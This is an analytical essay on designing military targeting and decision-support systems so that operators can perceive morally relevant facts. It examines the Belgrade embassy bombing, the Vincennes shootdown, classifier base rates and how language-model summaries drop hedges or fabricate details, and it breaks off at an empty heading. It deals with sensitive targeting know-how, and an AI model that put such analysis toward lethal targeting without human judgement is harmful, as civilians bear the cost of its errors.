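# Design for responsibility: engineering military systems so that operators can still make moral judgements

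## What is design for responsibility?

Design for responsibility is the principle that engineers should build weapon systems and military software so that their users can see and weigh the facts that bear on whether an attack is permissible, and answer for the result. The phrase comes from *Design for responsibility* (2015), by Tjerk de Greef, who worked on interactive systems at Delft University of Technology, and Alex Leveringhaus, who worked on ethics at Oxford and Delft. They had published a forerunner, *Safeguarding moral perception and responsibility via a partnership approach* (2013), in the proceedings of a Marseille conference on decision making.

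Armed forces normally want a person to approve an attack, but that person rarely sees the target directly. She sees a video feed, a symbol on a map, a database entry or a software recommendation, and other people or systems have already determined what appears on her screen. She can have full authority and follow the correct procedure, yet still lack a fact that would have made her refuse. Design for responsibility addresses this problem. Others involved in the attack can also lack such facts, so "operator" here means anyone who uses such a system to prepare, recommend, approve or carry out a use of force, from the analyst to the commander.

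### From sensor to strike

Targeting typically has five steps. Sensors and analysts gather data (sensing). A person or machine proposes attacking an object or person (nomination). Somebody examines the proposal (review), somebody with authority accepts it (approval), and a crew or weapon carries out the attack (strike).

NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how a false belief can pass through all five. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reconstructed the error. The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav procurement agency and had its street address. An intelligence officer looked for the address on three maps, none of which marked the agency or showed the embassy where it then stood. The officer used land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate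 location, and chose the wrong building. Reviewers then checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against what an analyst had entered in the database, a procedure the committee called circular, since nobody rechecked what the building was. Very late, another intelligence officer began to suspect a mistake, but the doubt never reached a manager who could have stopped the strike. The attack killed three people and injured about fifteen.

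People nominated, reviewed and approved that target with paper maps and an ordinary database. The problem is therefore older than artificial intelligence, although software now does some of the work that analysts and reviewers did in 1999.

A decision-support system gathers, filters or ranks information, or recommends an action, but leaves the release of the weapon to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the US Department of Defense definition that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) use in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Their example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. They concede that the definition is very broad, since it also covers missile shields such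 as Iron Dome and arguably even landmines.

The operator of a Harpy makes their last judgement when they activate it, and a radar can move next to a school in the hours that follow. A person using decision-support software still decides about the particular target, but on the basis of facts the software has selected. Design for responsibility covers both cases. De Greef and Leveringhaus wrote mostly about drones, ship defences and sentry robots, but their argument applies at least as well to decision support, because the operator's claim to be in charge there depends entirely on what the screen shows.

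### The facts that an attack turns on

The law of armed conflict is fairly definite about which facts an operator needs. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States had not joined it when the ICTY committee wrote, but the committee regarded the treaty's definition of a military objective as generally accepted customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICTY committee's easy cases are a munitions factory, which is a military objective, and an unoccupied church, which is not. Many objects are harder to classify because a building's use can change without any change to its structure. The Protocol therefore requires attackers to presume that a school, house or place of worship is not serving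 the enemy's military action when its use is in doubt.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. NATO bombed the studios of Serbian state television at 2.20 in the morning on 23 April 1999, killing between 10 and 17 people. Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours. The ICTY committee assessed the bombing as part of an attack on a whole communications network and, on that basis, did not find the deaths clearly disproportionate. Whether or not the committee was right, the person approving such a strike needs at least an estimate of how many people work in the building at night and how long the station will stay off the air.

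Attackers must take precautions to find these things out and act on them. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military. On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots flying at about 15,000 feet bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. Someone voiced doubt about the convoy at around 12.40, and an order suspended the attacks at around 13.00. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from that height. If that is right, the video gave a better picture than the pilots' own eyes, but it was not used in time to guide the decision.

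De Greef and Leveringhaus use a slightly different list (necessity, discrimination and proportionality) and define proportionality more loosely than the Protocol does. They describe it as a ban on using more force than the military objective requires, which is closer to necessity. The difference matters to designers because a display could meet the looser definition by relating the size of the bomb to the target, but to meet the Protocol's it would also have to show who lives near the target.

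### Knowledge, control and situation awareness

Philosophers have long held that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she knew what she was doing and had control over whether she did it. The pairing goes back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. A later paper with a similar title, *Designing for Responsibility*, lists four conditions (moral agency, freedom, control and knowledge) and warns that algorithmic decision-making can undermine them. Knowledge and control matter most in the military cases.

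The bomber crew in the embassy strike could have held their bombs, but they lacked the knowledge that they should. In a strike on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia less than four weeks earlier, on 12 April 1999, the knowledge came too late. A passenger train moved onto the bridge while a guided bomb was already in flight. According to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the pilot was watching the aim point on a screen of about five inches and saw the movement with less than a second to go, too late to steer the bomb away. On this account, he did not know about the train while he still had control of where the bomb would land. A technical report by a German national, Ekkehard Wenz, disputed Clark's timing, but the ICTY committee thought that even on Wenz's estimate the pilot probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

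The bridge also shows that situation awareness, a familiar engineering goal, is not enough for moral judgement. Human-factors specialists, following the engineer Mica Endsley, divide it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For the task of destroying a bridge, the pilot's awareness was good at all three. He saw the span, understood where it lay relative to his crosshairs, and correctly projected that the bomb would arrive there, but he knew nothing about the people on the train. An air-defence operator may likewise know the position, speed and heading of every track on her display, and which ones pose a threat, without knowing which ones carry passengers.

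De Greef and Leveringhaus use "moral perception" for the missing knowledge of the morally relevant facts of a particular situation. Moral judgement is the separate step of weighing those facts and deciding whether to go ahead, and it is meaningless unless the operator can actually refuse.

The objection that moral perception is only situation awareness under another name has some merit. Endsley's three levels don't exclude civilians, and if a specification lists "who is on the bridge" among the elements an operator has to perceive, then failing to notice a train is an ordinary failure of situation awareness. The two authors also switch from one term to the other when they imagine an operator pleading a lack of "full situational awareness". But if whoever writes the specification lists only tracks, threats and aim points, a system can pass every test of situation awareness and still leave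 its operator morally blind.

### The argument of 2015

The case that de Greef and Leveringhaus make has four steps:

1. Since the Nuremberg trials of leading Nazis, an order does not by itself excuse the soldier who carries it out. Soldiers therefore have to assess their orders.
2. To assess an order, a soldier needs the morally relevant facts.
3. Operators increasingly get those facts, or fail to get them, through technology.
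4. The people who design the technology therefore help to determine whether anyone can fairly hold the operator responsible.

The authors begin with the philosopher Larry May. They read him as saying that a soldier who pleads superior orders must show more than that the order came through the proper chain of command. He must also show that the act was legitimate as far as he could tell and that he had no way to avoid it. They call these the moral perception criterion and the moral choice criterion, and the two correspond roughly to knowledge and control. May is more lenient than this summary suggests, since *Superior Orders, Duress, and Moral Perception* (2004) argues for an expanded understanding of such defences.

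In the step about technology, the authors accept that technology can sometimes help. An operator who is far from the fighting is under less stress and may read a scene more accurately. In the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, on their account, frightened soldiers took everything they saw as confirmation of their fears. Drones also carry better sensors than fighter jets and can watch for longer. But a machine may filter the data and pass on too little, or it may pass on so much that one person cannot find the fact that matters.

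Design for responsibility therefore requires engineers to be sensitive to how different technologies affect operators' moral perception, including the psychology of how people take in information. It also requires them to minimise any distortion or unnecessary restriction of that perception. Only the second requirement constrains the product, because an engineer could meet the first by studying operators without changing the design.

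That demand depends on which omissions count as "unnecessary", and the paper gives no measure for deciding. Every display leaves things out, and an operator who received everything would be no better off than one who received too little. The paper proposes a partnership in which operator and machine each form a separate view of the scene and divide the tasks by explicit agreement. It recommends this over taking the person out of the decision, and describes sound design of this kind as one of an engineer's central moral obligations.

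### Does a bad interface excuse the operator?

The argument also assumes that ignorance produced by an interface weakens the operator's responsibility. De Greef and Leveringhaus write that, since Nuremberg, an accused person has to prove that he could not have acquired knowledge of the relevant facts. This is too strict as a general account of the law today. The University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces the relevant part of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. Unless some other rule applies, the court may convict only a person who acted with intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was avoidable.

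The same treaty treats the plea of superior orders separately. An order excuses a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. This rule was a compromise, as the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* recounts. One group of negotiators wanted orders to excuse international crimes only where they amounted to duress or necessity or led to a relevant mistake. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, likewise finds that orders can excuse only to a limited extent, through mistake of fact, mistake of law and duress. But he adds that soldiers obey partly by instinct, and he reads the treaty's provision as a defence based on that. Some national law is a little closer to the 2015 version. Under the Australian provision in CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order*, an entry in a legal database at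 the University of Nottingham, a defendant who pleads orders bears an evidential burden. This requires pointing to some evidence for the plea, which is much less demanding than proving that one could not have known.

Correcting the premise makes the worry more serious. If a sincere false belief can often defeat a criminal charge, then a display that reliably produces such beliefs also gives operators an excuse, and they need not show that they tried to question what it showed.

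The excuse is limited by what the operator had reason to suspect. The ICTY committee took the mental standard for an unlawful attack to be intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. It saw no basis for investigating the first bomb at Grdelica. The second bomb was different because the man guiding it knew by then that he had hit a train. He aimed at the other end of the bridge, but smoke and cloud covered the view, and the train had slid forward into the bomb's path. The committee's members disagreed about whether this was reckless but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

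The presumption in favour of schools and houses works in a similar way. It applies "in case of doubt", so an operator who knows she is unsure what a building is for cannot use her ignorance to justify attacking it. If her screen marks the building's use as unknown, she still has a duty to find out. If the screen instead shows the label "military" without showing that the label is ten years old, she has no doubt, and the rule meant to protect the people inside does not apply. The second screen looks more helpful, but an operator who relies on it is more likely to be excused for attacking the building.

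After the embassy bombing, some of the blame moved to other people, though not as criminal responsibility. The ICTY committee thought that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The committee's opinion is weaker evidence than a judgment would be, because it was only advising on whether to open an investigation and, as RFE/RL notes, it admitted that it had not spoken to the people who directed or carried out the bombing. But the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted its recommendation, as Amnesty International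 (2000) reported, and this ended the criminal question at the tribunal.

Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the same pattern with autonomous weapons. The commander can plead "epistemic constraints", meaning that she could not have foreseen what the weapon would do. Supervisors, manufacturers, programmers and those who reviewed the weapon for legality can each say that they played only a small part or that nobody could have tested the weapon for every battlefield. If nobody in the chain had the required intent or knowledge, nobody is guilty, even if the act would have been a war crime had a person decided on it. They think state compensation does not close this gap, because it repairs damage without condemning anyone for a wrong.

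Responsibility is most likely to fall on commanders, but the law only partly provides for this. The Rome Statute holds a military commander liable if she "should have known" of crimes by her forces and failed to act. But if a subordinate made an honest mistake, there is arguably no crime for her to have known about. The ICTY committee described a broader duty to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, but added that a few failures do not show such a system to be inadequate if it works in a very high percentage of cases.

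The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks the worry is manageable. In her view, a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where she can tell that it will act permissibly, and she is responsible for the harm if she uses it elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to systems that display information or make recommendations. An officer who relies on a system with known blind spots, in a place where they matter, can be blamed for that choice. The weakness in both cases is that the user must be able to find out where the blind spots are.

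## How does a system change what its operator perceives?

To find a system's blind spots, an operator has to know what happens to information before it reaches her screen. It usually goes through seven steps. Sensors and people collect data. Software then filters it, fuses reports that concern the same thing, classifies the result, ranks it against other results and displays it, and may also sound an alert. Some systems merge or repeat steps. Any step can remove a fact that bears on whether an attack is permissible, or add something that only looks like a fact.

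### What each step removes or adds

In an invented case, an army suspects that a two-storey workshop at the edge of a town is an arms store. Two years ago it was. Since then a family that fled fighting elsewhere has moved into the upper floor.

A drone can film a house's roof, its yard and the vehicles that come and go, but not who sleeps upstairs. Suppose a family is inside, and in any hour there is a 10% chance that one of them steps into view. The chance of seeing nobody in three hours is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. An entry reading "no civilians observed" would be true but nearly useless. It would be more useful if it also gave the number of hours watched and the time of day, because an analyst who had never looked could truthfully make the same entry.

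Nobody can watch all of the video, so software filters it and keeps the parts that match a request. If the request was for weapons, trucks and armed men, the software leaves out the washing on a line and the child's bicycle. It keeps the signs that the building is military and drops the signs that it is a home, so the operator sees evidence for only one conclusion.

Fusion joins reports that seem to concern the same person or object, and it can make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the workshop still holds arms. She then receives two reports, each four times as likely to appear if the arms are there as if they are not. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to 80%. If the second merely copies the first, the chance is only 50%, but software that cannot recognise the copy will still calculate 80%. People made the same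 mistake by hand in the circular check before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Fusion can also hide how old the data is and where sources disagree. A merged record often has one date, that of the latest update, and one entry for the building's use. A two-year-old report of an arms store then looks as recent as last week's picture of a truck. If a patrol saw children at the window and three older reports mention weapons, the merged entry may just read "arms store".

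Classification turns a score into a category. A building that scores 0.55 and one that scores 0.99 can both come out as "military", and the operator no longer sees that the first was almost as likely to be civilian. Without an "unknown" category, the software has to label doubtful cases as either military or civilian, which hides the doubt that would trigger the legal presumption that homes and schools are civilian.

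A different flaw of ranking is that something always comes top of the list, even when nothing on it should be attacked. The order depends on what the designers chose to score, such as military value, confidence in the identification or distance to the nearest aircraft. If the score leaves out expected civilian harm, the workshop with a family upstairs can rank above an empty depot.

The display matters most to operators who are far away. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that an interface mediates the remote operator's whole sensory connection with the machine. A red symbol on a map shows her a workshop's position and label at a glance, but it shows the people inside only if the designers included them. Layout also determines how much work it takes to learn a fact. On the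 USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

Finally, an alert directs attention towards whatever the designers thought urgent. A system may warn of an approaching missile but not of a family walking into the target area. Operators also learn to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. That inference is reasonable if the alert has worked a hundred times, but it is wrong when the software misses something.

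### Too little information and too much

These steps can leave an operator with too little information or too much. When she has too little, her screen doesn't show the family upstairs. She can't tell that anything is missing, because a file from which software has removed the washing line looks the same as the file on a building that never had one.

When a system gives the reviewer too much information, she can miss a fact that is in the file. Drone footage and other material arrive faster than one person can go through them. If the file on the workshop holds 400 items and she has ten minutes, she has a second and a half for each and could miss the patrol's note about children at item 312.

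Whether she receives too little information or too much, the operator approves the strike without knowing about the family. The difference may matter later, when somebody asks who was responsible. An operator who received too much will find it harder to say that nobody told her, because the log shows that the note was in her file. A manufacturer or an armed force that worries about liability therefore has a reason to pass on everything, which protects the organisation but doesn't help the people in the building.

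Filtering reduces information overload but worsens any shortage of information, so the amount of information an operator receives is a poor measure of whether a design restricts perception unnecessarily. A better test is whether the operator receives the facts that would change the decision, including those that count against an attack, in the time available.

### Stages and levels of automation

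Engineers have a standard way to describe how much of this work a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split it into four stages that roughly follow the way a person handles information:

1. Information acquisition: gathering data and filtering it.
2. Information analysis: combining data into an assessment, for example that a building is an arms store.
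3. Decision selection: choosing or recommending what to do about it.
4. Action implementation: carrying the choice out.

Most of the seven steps fall into the first two stages. Ranking belongs to the third stage if the list amounts to a recommendation. Displays and alerts can present the output of any stage.

Each stage can have its own level of automation, largely independent of the others. A hospital could have software that diagnoses a patient without any human input and still leave the treatment entirely to a doctor. A ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in 1978 starts with a person doing everything and ends with a computer acting alone. In between, the computer may offer a set of options, or it may pick one and go ahead unless a person vetoes it.

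The same combination is common in targeting, but the phrase "a human makes the decision" hides it. Software may gather and analyse all the information, while a person makes the decision and a crew carries out the strike. In Puscas's terminology, such a system is not autonomous as such, even though software may supply every fact its operator has.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. An analyst who once had to find out what a building was now checks an answer that is already on the screen, and she can do that without ever forming her own picture of the building.

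### What happens to people who only monitor

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave student volunteers a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist, and varied how much control the volunteers kept. When the expert system failed, volunteers with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions, and how much awareness they lost depended heavily on their level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program work out a route may not understand it, as they would have to if they worked it out themselves. Navigation was the only task, so competing work cannot explain the volunteers' loss of awareness.

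A 2014 meta-analysis included this experiment and 17 others. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is negative here if more automation goes with worse results. For the 1995 experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. It was zero for workload, so the volunteers lost awareness without any measurable reduction in workload.

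Other experiments came out differently. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, volunteers carried out a simulated control task, and here the correlation with situation awareness was +0.60. More automation went with better awareness and, oddly, with a heavier workload. The whole set of 18 gives a mixed picture:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
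|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Monitoring can make people lose track of a situation, but it doesn't always do so. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings for cars. In some earlier studies partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, and in others the workload was much the same as in manual driving. The US Army was also still studying the question in 2025. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) examines how the transparency of automation and the handoff of control affect workload, situation awareness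 and trust.

The 2014 analysis also suggested that people perform worse after a breakdown if their software had been selecting actions as well as gathering or analysing information. Six of the experiments compared software that selected an action with software that only handled information, and across them the correlation between action selection and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that having to choose keeps a person engaged with the situation, so the analysis recommended leaving operators at least some part in choosing and acting. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

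An experiment with weapons in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. Pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. They responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release.

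Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection criteria of the 2014 analysis reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system. They think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers would learn more by studying them directly and deriving design principles from them. A targeting headquarters with several databases and dozens of staff is much more like the systems they mean than a student using a navigation program is.

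The results are also hard to apply to moral perception because the experiments measured recovery from complete breakdowns, after which participants had to take over the task by hand. If a building is mislabelled, the system keeps running and nobody has to take over. The experiments therefore give little assurance that automated analysis is safe in targeting, where an undetected error of analysis can by itself cause a disaster, as it did in Belgrade. In the weapons experiment, the pilot kept control of the release, but the computer had already determined what the target was.

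### What "90% accurate" tells a reviewer

A display can mislead an operator even if its reliability figure is accurate, because it may be the wrong figure to show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army screens 100,000 people in a district and 1% of them are combatants. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
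|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 5,850 people, of whom 900 (about 15%) are combatants.

Now suppose that the reviewer's screen shows a name and the words "90% accurate". She will probably take this to mean that the person in front of her is 90% likely to be a combatant. In fact the 90% answers a different question, namely how many of the real combatants the classifier finds. She needs to know how many of the people it flags are combatants:

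900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 0.15

The gap is so wide because other people outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them adds more names to the list than correctly flagging most of the combatants. For nine out of ten names on the list to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand of the other people, but it flags fifty times that many.

"Accuracy" also commonly means the share of all classifications that are correct. Here that share is 95%, which sounds even better, but the measure does not help because a program that flagged nobody would classify 99% of the people in the district correctly.

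The screen should therefore show something like "about 15 in 100 people flagged here are combatants", along with where and when somebody established that figure. The place matters because the figure depends on what share of the local population are combatants. If the share is 10% in the next district, and the classifier's error rates stay the same, 67% of the people it flags there will be combatants. In a district where the share is one in a thousand, less than 2% will be. If the screen showed only "90% accurate", an operator who moved the system between these districts would see no change.

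It is fair to object that nobody would attack people because of a flag alone. A list that is 15% correct can be a useful lead, since it narrows the search from 100,000 people to 5,850 and loses only a tenth of the combatants. The accuracy of the approved list then depends on the human review. Suppose reviewers reject four out of five of the wrong names and keep every real combatant. They would approve 900 combatants and 990 other people, so fewer than half of the approved names would be correct. A reviewer who believes that a flag is 90% likely to be correct has little reason to be that thorough.

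A more serious objection is that an army at war rarely knows what share of a population are combatants, and may not know the classifier's error rates in that place either. The 15% would then be an estimate with a wide range, say 5% to 30%. But the reviewer ought to know that range too. Even 30% should leave her in serious doubt about any one name, whereas the label can make her feel sure.

### When a language model writes the summary

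A score or a database record has a fixed form, so an attentive operator may notice if the date field is blank. A generative language model can turn a pile of reports into a paragraph of ordinary prose. This combines filtering, fusion, classification and display in one step, and the paragraph has no blank field to show the operator that something was left out.

Suppose the file on the workshop contains three reports. In March, a source of unknown reliability said that armed men might be using the building. In June, a patrol saw children there. Last week, a drone photographed two trucks in the yard. A model could summarise these reports as "Armed men use the workshop as a base, and recent imagery shows two trucks in the yard." Nothing in the summary is invented, but it omits the "might", the source's unknown reliability, the date of the first report and the children. "Recent" applies only to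 the trucks, but it makes the armed men sound recent too. The operator has mostly lost provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from, how old it is and what processed it.

Models also make things up. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists fabricated outputs among the main weaknesses of battlefield AI, along with misclassification and decision processes that nobody can inspect. It calls for people to verify any lethal action. The article is a strategic analysis, not an experiment, so it supports the claim that the risk exists but not any estimate of how often it occurs. A missing "might" is harder for a reviewer to catch than an invented detail, because the rest of the sentence matches a report in the file, while the invented detail appears in none of the sources.

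Staff officers also drop hedges when they write summaries, and a model may be more consistent than a tired officer. But a commander can ask the officer how sure he was and what he left out, and the officer can remember. A model asked the same question will produce another fluent paragraph, which may not reflect how it produced the first. Several reviewers who read summaries from the same model may also all miss the same fact, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

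Repeated summarising makes this worse. Suppose that each round has an 80% chance of keeping a particular hedge. After three rounds, as the report passes from the analyst through a regional headquarters to the commander who approves the strike, the chance that the hedge remains is about 51%. The commander, who has the most authority to refuse the strike, is therefore the least likely to learn that there was any doubt.

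One response is to show more of how the software reached its conclusion. Puscas considers dashboards that do this for machine learning in general. She regards such efforts as important but warns that they add complexity, which can compromise human control. With a written summary, the operator can learn that someone saw children at the workshop only by opening the three reports, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

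## What did the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns teach designers?

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In each case a person could have prevented the shot. The Vincennes crew misreported correct computer data about the airliner. In Iraq, the Patriot's software misidentified the aircraft and its operators did not intervene.

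### The flight of Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis records its own data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare that data with what the crew remembered. His report is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

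The ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles. "Mode II" and "Mode III" are types of transponder signal. Any aircraft can send Mode III, but the crew associated one Mode II code with Iranian F-14 fighters.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
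|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, sending Mode III | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | Reported a Mode II code and a "possible F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; one officer said it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
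| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, still climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, still climbing | Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 |

Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner, which had never descended, at 13,500 feet. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

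### How the airliner became an F-14

The crew's identification supervisor checked the aircraft's transponder on a separate indicator, which picked up replies from one chosen area. He had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The indicator showed a Mode II reply, which Fogarty thought could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far.

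The main computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, but the supervisor's report spread by voice, and another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the four large screens. These screens, each 42 inches square, were a main source of information for the captain and his senior officers. They could show an aircraft's position, course and speed with a label of up to 24 characters, but they could not show its altitude in real time. The altitude was the best evidence against the wrong identification, and it appeared only on a small console read-out.

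One screen also showed the civil air route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers counted the distance against it. The display was only partly to blame, since he also believed from experience that airliners kept to the centreline.

Even without the label, the crew would not have treated the aircraft as neutral. Local instructions required American ships to identify every track that started in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". This default was the opposite of the legal presumption that protects schools and houses in case of doubt. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, said after the shootdown that he would have the instructions corrected.

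### The missing rate of climb

The consoles showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats this as one of the main causes of the disaster. It quotes Lerner's 1989 account, in which controllers had to "compare data taken at different times" and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

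The calculation itself is easy. Aegis had the airliner at 11,400 feet at 06:53:31 and at 12,370 feet at the start of 06:54, which is a gain of 970 feet in 29 seconds:

970 / 29 × 60 ≈ 2,000 feet per minute, climbing

But the operator had to remember the first altitude and when he had read it. The ship's guns were firing, a hard turn had thrown books and equipment off the desks, and the internal voice circuit was so busy that people struggled to speak on it. An upward arrow would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing, without his having to compare altitudes from memory.

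The missing arrow explains only part of the error. Several crew members remembered the airliner at between 6,000 and 8,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, but it was at nearly 13,000. They could have read the correct altitude on a console without any arithmetic. Some of these memories may have formed afterwards. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

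Fogarty offered another explanation for the spoken reports. The man calling out the figures may have swapped range and altitude, or called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes. This was an easy mistake to make because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away. From then on, its range kept falling while its altitude kept rising.

The timeline also contains a possible source for the wrong speed. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, which a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using for it. About three minutes later, a British ship gave 4474 to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. Somebody called up 4474 for five seconds while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although Aegis had it at about 380. Fogarty found that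 no two aircraft had shared a number during the critical period, but this does not rule out somebody looking up the old number. The match could be a coincidence, but designers still have good reason not to let a system reuse a number for a different aircraft within minutes.

### Was it the display or the stress?

Cummings cites van den Hoven (1994) for the claim that the investigation blamed an inadequate and overly complex display. Fogarty actually put more weight on the state of the crew. He judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that nobody had been negligent. Because the recordings and the testimony disagreed, he asked Navy medical specialists for advice, and he concluded from it that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The specialists called the pattern "scenario fulfillment": someone who already believes that a fighter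 is attacking may reject whatever doesn't fit. (Cummings also has the airliner climbing away from the ship. It was climbing, but it was flying towards the Vincennes.)

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, commanders had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

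Stress and display design together contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. If stress makes people see what they expect, a display that hides the contrary fact makes the problem worse. When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew, but the military also recommended changes to the displays. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest.

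The officers disagreed about whether this would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one fact would have settled the matter. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and without the F-14 label it would still have been an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship from Iran.

Crist's argument is stronger. Rogers had planned to shoot at 20 miles, but at that distance he waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions from the aircraft. He was evidently open to contrary evidence when it reached him. Fogarty also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. That remains a guess, since Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

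The USS Sides is an imperfect comparison. Someone on board judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of the crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. But the Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not in the gun battle, and the airliner was not heading straight for the Sides. Its crew had both different displays and less stress, so their success cannot show which of these differences mattered more.

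Crowe at first repeated the false altitude to the public, saying that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later pointed out.

### The Navy's response

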